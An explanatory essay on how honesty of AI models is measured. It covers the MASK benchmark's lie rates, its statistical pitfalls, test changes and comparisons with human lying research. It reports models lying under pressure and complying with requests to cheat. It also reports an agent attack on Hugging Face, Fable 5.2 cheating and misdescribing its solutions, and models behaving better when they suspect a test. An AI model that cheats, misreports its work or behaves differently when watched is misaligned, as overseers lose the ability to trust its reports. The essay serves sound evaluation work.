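Even when the prompts are identical, the ranking can depend on the denominator used to calculate the lie rate. In Ren and colleagues' 2025 results, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, had the lowest lie rate. It lied on 13.1% of the prompts, about half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was also honest on fewer prompts than any other model in the table.

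| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies among clear answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 48.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 35.8% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 81.6% |

The last column divides each model's lies by the number of prompts on which it either lied or was honest. Claude has the lowest rate by this measure, although its rate per prompt was the eighth-lowest, and Llama 3.2 1B drops to fourth.

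The "neither" column combines evasions with missing beliefs, which a tester should treat differently. Evasions belong in the denominator of the lie rate, because a model that declines to write a false press statement could have lied. The tester should leave out prompts where the model has no belief about the fact, since it couldn't have lied there, at least by MASK's definition.

The fairest denominator would therefore include the prompts a model evaded and exclude those on which it had no belief, but the table doesn't separate the two. With that denominator, Llama's rate could be from 13.1% to 48.5%, and Claude's from 26.6% to 35.8%. Llama would have a higher rate than Claude if it had no belief on more than about 51% to 63% of the prompts, depending on Claude's exact rate. This is possible for such a small model.

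MASK's usual honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so evasions and missing beliefs raise it. A model that answered every prompt by changing the subject would score 100%. Scale Labs acknowledges that the score goes up for models with unclear beliefs. Evasions and missing beliefs together make up about 25% to 35% of the results on its leaderboard, compared with 73% for Llama 3.2 1B, so the distortion there is smaller.

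### Do larger models lie more?

Missing beliefs also complicate the finding that models trained with more computing power are less honest. Small models often have no stable belief, which makes them look more honest than large ones. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the cases where beliefs were missing. The correlation between computing power and honesty, originally −0.60, became weaker but stayed negative. They found no correlation with the version of the score that uses ten runs per prompt.

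Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The lie rate per prompt more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, from 15.4% to 49.2%. Among clear answers, where the model either lied or was honest, the rate rises only from 49% to 68%. Leaving out the other answers therefore removes much of the apparent effect of size, but not all of it.

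Ren and colleagues take the remaining correlation to mean that as models learn more facts, they use the extra knowledge to lie more often than to refuse or answer honestly. This reading is reasonable, but the analysis covers 27 models from only five families, and models in a family share training methods, so it is much less informative than 27 independent cases would be. The results are better evidence that size alone doesn't make models honest than that size makes them dishonest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of its time, had the lowest lie rate among clear answers. Ren and colleagues think that high honesty scores probably come from design decisions and later training.

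### How large a gap has to be

Two models can also get different lie rates by chance, because the 1,500 prompts are only a sample of those that people could have written. For a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error is 1.14 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate of 26.6% and 1.16 points for Llama 3.1 405B's 28.0%. If the two models had answered separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(1.14² + 1.16²), or 1.63 points, which is larger than the 1.4-point gap itself. If the models were equally likely to lie, a gap of at least 1.4 points would appear about 39% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, a tester would need about 16,000 prompts for each model.

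The models answered the same prompts, which allows a more precise comparison. Some prompts tend to elicit lies from almost every model, and others from almost none. If the models answered separate samples, one might get more of the prompts that elicit lies by chance. Using the same prompts for both removes that source of error.

Only the prompts on which one model lies and the other doesn't can then separate them. If *b* is the number on which only the first model lies, and *c* the number on which only the second does, the standard error of the gap is

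√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Claude lied on 399 prompts and Llama on 420. Ren and colleagues published these rates but not the results for each prompt, so the overlaps in the next table are invented.

| Both lie | Only Claude lies | Only Llama lies | Gap, with 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 112 (as if unrelated) | 287 | 308 | 1.4 ± 3.2 points |
| 300 | 99 | 120 | 1.4 ± 1.9 points |
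| 360 | 39 | 60 | 1.4 ± 1.3 points |

The lie rates are the same in every row, but a tester could conclude that Llama lies more only from the last row. Anthropic used this kind of paired test in the Mythos 5 card to compare three Claude models' destructive actions. Readers could run the test themselves if testers published the number of prompts on which both models lied, only one lied, or neither lied.

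Comparing many models also produces false positives. Thirty models make 435 pairs, and even if all 30 were equally honest, about 22 pairs would differ significantly at the usual 5% level.

A standard error also accounts only for chance. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an honesty score of 72.3% and Llama 3.1 405B has 61.4%, an 11-point gap, although they nearly tied in Ren and colleagues' results. The leaderboard uses 500 private prompts from the full set of 1,500. If both sources had measured Llama the same way, it would have lied on 38.6% of the private prompts but only about 22.7% of the other 1,000. That difference is about six standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation. A difference in the prompts is also unlikely, because Scale Labs collected both sets by the same method. The judge model, the settings or the version of Llama may have changed. Whatever the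 reason, it isn't safe to compare one model's score from the paper with another's from the leaderboard.

The leaderboard's margins of error may also understate the uncertainty. Llama's published margin is ±2.0 points, but the formula gives ±4.3 for 500 prompts. The published margin probably reflects only how much the score varied between repeated runs, not how much it would vary with different prompts.

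Scale Labs ranks each model by how many others are clearly better, meaning that their margins of error don't overlap with its own. A wide margin overlaps with more of the others, so a model measured less precisely can rank above one with a higher score. For example, Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning is fifth with 87.9 ± 3.8, while a model with 89.7 ± 0.8 is seventh.

### MASK scores in 2026

Recent models score much higher. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Mythos Preview, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had the same high honesty rate on MASK, and that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the card's charts, puts the rates at 95.4% for Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

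Newer models haven't always been more honest. In June, Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. In September, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 by about four standard errors. Anthropic has since replaced Mythos 5.1, as announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic uses MASK's public prompts, which may be in training data. This is less worrying because the improvement also appears on the private leaderboard, whose prompts developers weren't supposed to have seen. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% there and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1%, both with extended reasoning. However, the private prompts are of the same six types as the public ones.

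At these levels, labelling errors matter more than they did in 2025. A score of 95.4% leaves lies on 4.6% of the prompts. In Ren and colleagues' check, the automated results disagreed with human labels on 13.6% of the examples. Newer judge models may do better, but a large share of the remaining "lies" could be false alarms, and a gap of one or two points between leading models may come from the judge's errors as much as from real differences between the models.

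### When the test changes

Developers often replace a test once models score close to the maximum, because the test no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic did this with its false-premise test, which covers things that don't exist, such as an invented theory. Anthropic first asks a model whether the theory exists, and then how people usually apply it. A model counts as dishonest if it says the theory doesn't exist but answers the second question as if it did.

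For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic made the questions much harder and warned that the results were "not directly comparable to prior figures". *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives the new honesty rates as 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5. These three rates can be compared because Anthropic ran the older models on the new questions too. A reader who compared the 80.0% with a score from an earlier card could easily conclude that Claude had become less honest.

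Anthropic's test of whether a model admits to being an AI shows how much the choice of scenarios can change a model's score. A system prompt tells the model to play a human professional, and the user then tries to find out whether they are talking to a person. Mythos 5 was truthful in 99% of the original scenarios. Anthropic then added a harder set, with firmer instructions to stay in character and less direct questions, such as a request to meet in person. The same model was truthful in 58% of these.

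The ranking also changed. Mythos 5 was ahead of every Opus model in the original comparison but slightly behind Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on the harder set. Readers can see this because Anthropic published both sets of results together. If it had published only the new results, readers might have blamed the model for its lower rank.

Figures can also change when the test has the same name and the model is supposedly the same. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI altered several results in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra within hours of posting it. The first version listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol's rate was about three times Astra's. A later version listed 2% and 9.4%, which made Sol's rate nearly five times Astra's. OpenAI had restored the original figures by the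 next day. Hallucinations are usually errors, not lies, but comparing lie rates poses the same problem.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said the changes were corrections meant to give its best estimates. Not all of them favoured OpenAI, since two Claude models' scores on a healthcare test went up. But if scores normally vary by a few points, that variation is about as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate.

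Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that Astra's system card doesn't even give the number of items in the hallucination test. The number matters because chance could easily move the rate from 4.2% to 2% between two runs with 200 items, but would rarely do so with 1,000. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who didn't find the late changes surprising, wants companies to explain what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score. This modest requirement would have answered most of the questions about Astra's figures.

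### Training towards the test

An AI system's lie rate may fall on a test without falling much elsewhere. Kessler observed that most politicians quickly drop a claim that has earned four Pinocchios. Their records then improve even if they are no more careful about other claims. An AI developer can similarly lower a model's lie rate by training it until it stops failing a known test.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, suspects that something like this happened with Astra. OpenAI had tested Astra on hard problems that tempted it to cheat, in conditions similar to those behind the attack, and reported a cheating rate of 0.0%. Transformer quotes Greenblatt as saying he was not encouraged that several kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to about zero. He thought this suggested "whack-a-mole / papering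 over specific problems", with the underlying drives still in place.

The opposing view is that the zero could reflect real success, since removing the cause of the cheating would have lowered the rate on this test in the same way. OpenAI describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm. Transformer, though very critical of the release, accepts that the system card contains extensive results suggesting that Astra is better aligned than earlier models.

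If training removed the cause, related misbehaviour that the developer didn't test or train against should also become rare, but if it removed only the symptoms, that misbehaviour should continue. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding tasks, which was separate from the cheating test, serious flags fell by about half between Sol and Astra. That fits a mixture of the two explanations better than either alone. The comparison is rough, because the flags covered other kinds of misbehaviour and Astra may have recognised some of the simulations.

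*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides a more direct, though preliminary, comparison using a set of tests that tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall and almost never in most of the environments, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. In some of Fable's flagged runs that at first looked like grader mistakes, a closer reading showed that Fable had cheated and then misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code.

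In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 therefore cheated about 60% as often as Fable 5.1 without the line, but only about 13% as often with it. The size of the improvement depends heavily on how obvious the test is. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

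Anthropic's own measurements also suggest that awareness of tests differs between models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company looked inside its models for signs that they treated a situation as a test and let this shape a choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed behaviour. Without one, we can't tell how much of any difference in honesty between these models would remain if none of them suspected a test.

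A tester can check for training towards a test by writing a second test of the same kind after both models have finished training. Suppose the lie rate on the known test falls from 30% in the old model to 0% in the new one, but on the fresh test it falls only from 30% to 20%. Then a third of the improvement has carried over. The tester has to give both models the fresh test, because otherwise the new model's 20% could be due to easier questions rather than improvement.

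## Comparing AI systems with people

Nobody can yet say whether a model that lies on 5% of MASK's prompts is more or less honest than a person in the same position. Psychologists and economists have counted people's lies for decades, but even the figures that look comparable to a model's lie rate measure different things.

### Lies per day

The best-known figures on how often people lie come from diaries. In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 college students and 70 community members to record, for a week, every lie they told and every social interaction of ten minutes or more. The students averaged 1.96 lies a day and the community members 0.97.

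The researchers defined a lie as any intentional attempt to mislead someone, so their count includes misleading gestures and true statements meant to mislead. The only lie participants didn't have to record was answering "fine" to a routine "How are you?" Participants stayed anonymous and could write "rather not say" instead of describing a lie. Even so, the count depends on people noticing, remembering and admitting their own lies.

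Many of these lies would never appear in a fact-check or an AI benchmark. In both groups, about a quarter of the lies involved pretending to feel more positive about something than the speaker did, such as telling a woman that her muffins were the best ever. MASK leaves out subjective questions, so insincere praise of this kind would not affect a model's score.

*The Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota, Levine and Boster, 2010) instead used an online survey of 1,000 American adults, who reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The mean was 1.65, but 59.9% reported no lies, and 5.3% reported half of the total. Without those 53 people, the mean would have been about 0.87. The common statement that Americans tell one or two lies a day is true of the average, but fewer than a quarter of respondents reported telling one or two.

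A survey of a single day can't distinguish habitual liars from people who happened to lie a lot that day, or occasional liars from people who never lie. About 95% of DePaulo and colleagues' participants recorded at least one lie during their week. UAB News (2021) describes a longer study by Levine, Serota and Tony Docan-Morgan, in which more than 630 people reported their lies every day for three months. About three-quarters consistently told between zero and two lies a day, while about 6% averaged more than six and the top 1% more than 15. Prolific liars therefore seem to be a real group, though people also lied more on some days than on others.

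This skew makes "more honest than the average person" a weak claim. Suppose 80 out of 100 people lie on 5% of a test's prompts and the other 20 lie on 80%. The average is 20%, so a model that lies on 15% of the prompts lies less often than the average, but three times as often as most of the people. Anyone who publishes a human average should also publish the median and the spread.

### From lies per day to lies per opportunity

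A daily count of lies means little without the number of chances to lie, so DePaulo and colleagues treated every social interaction as one chance. The students told 0.31 lies per interaction and the community members told 0.20. The researchers described this as lying in one of every three interactions and one of every five. The true share of interactions that included a lie could be lower in both groups, because a person can tell several lies in one interaction.

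Serota and colleagues found another flaw in the ratio. Participants recorded an interaction shorter than ten minutes only if they had lied in it, so the short, honest ones are missing and the ratio is too high. The effect on longer conversations is probably small, since only about a tenth of the lies came from short ones. But we can't use the diaries to estimate how often people lie in brief exchanges, which are most like a question to a chatbot.

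The example below shows how much it matters what counts as an opportunity to lie. It uses an invented person who tells two lies a day and invented daily numbers of opportunities.

| What counts as an opportunity | Opportunities per day | Lies per opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A situation that gives the person a reason to lie | 4 | 50% |
| A conversation of ten minutes or more | 6 | 33% |
| A message or a turn in a conversation | 200 | 1% |
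| A single statement | 1,000 | 0.2% |

The person's behaviour is the same in every row, but the highest rate is 250 times the lowest. If a model lies in 1% of its replies, a writer could call it 33 times as honest as this person, equally honest or one-fifth as honest, depending on which row they use.

A model's reply is most like a message, and at least one study has counted deceptive messages. Scientific American's *This Is How Often People Lie in a Day* reports that Madeline Smith and her colleagues had people review their 30 most recent text messages. About 23% found no deceptive messages, and the vast majority of the others said that 10% or fewer of their messages contained lies. Counting lies by message fits ordinary chatbot use better than counting lies per day, but people judged their own messages, and they text each other about different things than they discuss with chatbots.

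MASK corresponds to the row for situations that give a reason to lie. Diaries don't provide a count of those situations, because a participant who was tempted to lie but told the truth recorded it as an ordinary conversation.

### Lies told for money

Economists and psychologists create such situations in the laboratory. In one game, participants roll a die in private and are paid more for reporting a higher number. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, explains that researchers cannot identify any individual report as a lie, but they can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce.

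Suppose 100 people each toss a coin in private and win a prize for reporting heads. About 50 should see heads, so if 75 report heads, about 25 have lied. The lie rate is about 25% if we count all participants, or about 50% if we count only those who saw tails and could gain by lying.

In sender–receiver games, researchers can identify individual lies directly because they know what the sender knew. The sender knows which of two options pays each player more and sends a message about them to the receiver, who then chooses one. The sender can earn more by falsely recommending the option that is worse for the receiver.

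*The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined the results of hundreds of experiments with these games. On average, 51% of participants lied in sender–receiver games, 52% in die-roll games and 30% in coin-flip games. In a fourth kind of game, participants could exaggerate how many number puzzles they had solved, and 48% did so. Similar percentages of people lied in the die-roll and puzzle games, but liars in the die-roll games claimed a much larger share of the available money, a difference that a lie rate based on counting liars does not measure.

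The results behind these averages vary widely. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that experiments usually find between 40% and nearly 70% of people completely honest, but one found almost no cheating. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research blog Data Colada, argued that an average of such different experiments means very little. One die-roll experiment used 12 Franciscan nuns, who didn't appear to lie for their own benefit. Of the 163 coin-flip results, 48 came from a single paper that offered people a chocolate for reporting the winning side of a coin. If the meta-analysis had counted that paper as one result, the coin-flip average would have been 35% instead of 30%.

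They also questioned how the meta-analysis estimated the number of liars. In one experiment, 60 people tossed a coin four times and earned a euro for each tail. Nobody reported zero tails, so the meta-analysis recorded that everybody had lied. But if everybody had reported honestly, only about four people would have reported zero tails, so the absence of such reports is weak evidence about the other 56.

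Gerlach and colleagues accepted some corrections but replied that the main result still held, with 50% of people lying in die-roll games and 30% in coin-flip games. They agreed that these averages describe the experiments researchers happened to run. That seems right, so neither figure is a general rate of human lying, even for people who can win money by lying.

### Why the figures don't line up

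Fact-checks of politicians are no better as a human baseline, because they cover unusual people and mostly statements that a journalist had reason to doubt. As Markowitz and colleagues point out, politicians can also lie about things nobody can fact-check, such as their opinions. The methods behind the main human figures differ from MASK's at almost every step.

| Figure | Divided by | Reason to lie | Evidence of a lie |
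| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diaries and surveys | Days or long conversations | Whatever the day brings | The liar's own report |
| Die-roll and coin-flip games | Participants | A small prize | Results that chance can't explain |
| Sender–receiver games | Senders | Money at another player's expense | A message that contradicts what the sender knew |
| Fact-checks of politicians | Claims that a journalist chose, or no denominator | Political advantage | Usually only that the claim is false |
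| MASK | Prompts written to tempt a model | A role or request in the prompt | A contradiction of the model's neutral answers |

Even if half of people lie for money and a model lied on only 27% of MASK's prompts, the model isn't necessarily more honest. The people might have lied on 10% of MASK's prompts or on 70%. A player who wants two dollars has different reasons to lie than an assistant that has to write a misleading grant proposal, and adjusting the denominator wouldn't show how one would behave in the other's place.

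### People and models with the same instructions

The most useful experiments that put people and models in the same position are in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 390 people as "principals", who wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf. The instructions went to 975 other people, who acted as human agents, and to four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

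When the instructions asked for honesty, people and models overwhelmingly reported the rolls correctly. But when a principal wanted the agent to cheat as much as possible, the models complied with about 95% of requests. In a second experiment, agents reported a principal's earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully across the two experiments.

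The comparison has two strengths. The difference remained when the researchers swapped some of the instructions, giving people ones written for machines and models ones written for people. The researchers also paid the human agents for following instructions, which gave people a financial reason to cheat that the models lacked, but people still refused more often.

These results do not show that language models in general are less honest than people. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the result also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added a line forbidding the agent to misreport the rolls, compliance with requests to cheat fell sharply. The experiments measure willingness to cheat on request, as some of MASK's prompts do, and provide little evidence about lies that a model tells without being asked.

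The same research also shows that human baselines can vary widely. When participants reported their own die rolls, with no agent involved and at most six cents at stake per roll, about 95% were honest. In Gerlach and colleagues' meta-analysis, about half of the people in die-roll games lied. That estimate is an upper limit, which may explain part of the gap. The small stakes may also have contributed, though Gerlach and colleagues found a clear link between larger prizes and more lying only in coin-flip and sender–receiver games. A tester who took a human lying rate from the literature on die-roll reports could therefore choose either 5% or 50%.

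*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared language models with people in Mafia, a party game in which a secret group tries to avoid discovery by the other players. The researchers tested how accurately members of the secret group could be identified from transcripts, and the models were consistently harder to detect than people. This is evidence that models can deceive skilfully, but not that they do so often, because the rules of Mafia require some players to deceive and everyone playing knows it.

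*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean the user lost a raise. The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first. The researchers contrast this increase with earlier experiments in which people became less honest when they had time to think, but they did not test models and people on the same task.

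Those earlier experiments used other tasks, and the models were advising somebody else to give up a raise, which is easier than giving up one's own. To find out whether reasoning affects people and models in opposite ways, researchers would have to ask people for advice on the same dilemmas and vary how long they had to think.

### What a human baseline for MASK would need

No published study appears to have tested people on MASK's prompts. Such a study would be possible, but sending the prompts to volunteers would not be enough, because several steps that are easy with a model are hard with a person.

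Establishing what a person believes is difficult because people remember earlier questions. A tester can put MASK's neutral questions to a model in a fresh conversation, where it has no memory of the others. But a person who has just said that the poverty rate was above 5% may avoid contradicting that a minute later, or may guess what the study is about. The tester could ask the neutral questions a week apart from the pressure prompts and mix them with unrelated ones, though some people will look up the answer in the meantime.

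It would be easier to begin with prompts that supply the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* describes one such type among MASK's six, in which the system prompt privately gives the model specific facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. A person can read the same facts on a briefing sheet, so people and models start with the same information. The tester then only has to check that the person understood the sheet.

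Matching the stakes is harder. A volunteer who plays a press officer has no salary to lose, and a model never has one. Offering people a bonus for pleasing the client gives them a reason to lie that the model lacks. Without a bonus, they may treat the task as a writing exercise in which no reader will be deceived, much as a model may when it recognises a test. It is probably best to run both versions and report them separately. Telling participants that a fictional client is real would make the pressure more convincing, but it raises ethical problems and may not work as intended, since Gerlach and colleagues found less lying in experiments that misled their participants.

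The tester also has to decide how to count people who refuse. A model that won't write a false statement still produces a reply, which MASK can label as honest or evasive, but a person may close the browser. If the tester drops these people from the results, the remaining sample will look more willing to lie than the group that started. The tester should therefore keep each unfinished prompt in the denominator, in a separate category.

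The same raters should label all the answers without knowing who wrote them. They will still sometimes be able to tell, because people write shorter and less polished answers than most models. If a judge model does the labelling, the tester should check it separately on the human answers and on each model's answers.

Prolific liars affect how many people the study needs. One person's answers tend to resemble one another, as repeated runs of one prompt do, and the same formula applies. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3 and 50 people answer 30 prompts each, their 1,500 answers contain about as much information as 155 answers from different people. If 500 people answer three prompts each, their 1,500 answers contain about as much information as 940 answers from different people.

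*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, asks developers to report how they recruited people for a human baseline, how many took part and what their qualifications were. It also asks them to describe any important differences between the human test and the AI test, or to explain why there is no human baseline. Honesty tests could adopt these rules almost unchanged, adding a requirement to report what participants stood to gain by lying.

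### Which people to choose

The choice of participants can change the baseline as much as the choice of prompts. In the meta-analysis, 63% of observations came from students. The share of liars was about 11 percentage points higher in experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, than in experiments with students. Lying was about 15 points less common in field experiments than in laboratories, after allowing for other differences. Younger people and men lied slightly more often.

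The University of Oregon's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?* describes a study in which 250 people recorded their interactions and lies for a week. Differences between people predicted lying better than whether they were calling, texting or emailing. This gives some support for using typed answers to compare AI systems with people, and more reason to choose the people carefully.

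For many of MASK's prompts, professionals are the obvious people to compare a model with. A company thinking of replacing its press officers with a model needs to know what press officers would write, and it can't learn that from members of the public. Press officers may be more willing to defend an employer, but they also know that a false statement can end a career, and they have practice at saying something true that doesn't answer the question. They could therefore lie less often than the public but evade questions much more often.

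The public is a better baseline for a model that answers ordinary people's questions, or for a general claim that a model is "more honest than humans". A study could include both the public and press officers. If members of the public lied on 30% of the prompts, press officers on 15%, and a model on 20%, the model would be more honest than the public but a worse choice than press officers for press work.

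### One model in millions of conversations

Even a perfect human baseline would compare a population of different individuals with copies of a single model. People differ in character, and a few of them tell a large share of the lies, but copies of a model given the same instructions have the same tendencies. If a certain prompt leads the model to lie, it will probably lie to most users who send that prompt.

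This changes how much a refusal matters. Suppose a manager wants someone to falsify a report, and each employee has a 30% chance of agreeing. If the manager asks five employees who decide independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one agrees, but anyone who refuses could report the manager. Asking a model is much less risky, and if it agrees, other managers can use it too. If it reliably refuses, asking another copy won't help, though the manager can try a different model.

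People may also seek out a dishonest agent. In a study by Köbis and colleagues, principals could choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If users choose models the same way, an average over all the models on the market will understate how often the models in use lie for their users.

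The number of replies also matters. A model that lies in one reply out of 10,000 would be more honest than almost anyone, but in a billion replies it would tell 100,000 lies. Köbis and colleagues similarly argue that if machines make it easier to delegate tasks, total cheating can rise even if people ask machines to cheat no more often than they ask one another.

A large total number of lies isn't a reason to call the model less honest than a person, just as a larger number of patient deaths isn't a reason to call a busy doctor worse than one who sees few patients. A developer who finds out why the model lies may be able to correct every copy at once, whereas the prolific liars in Serota and colleagues' survey would each have to change individually.
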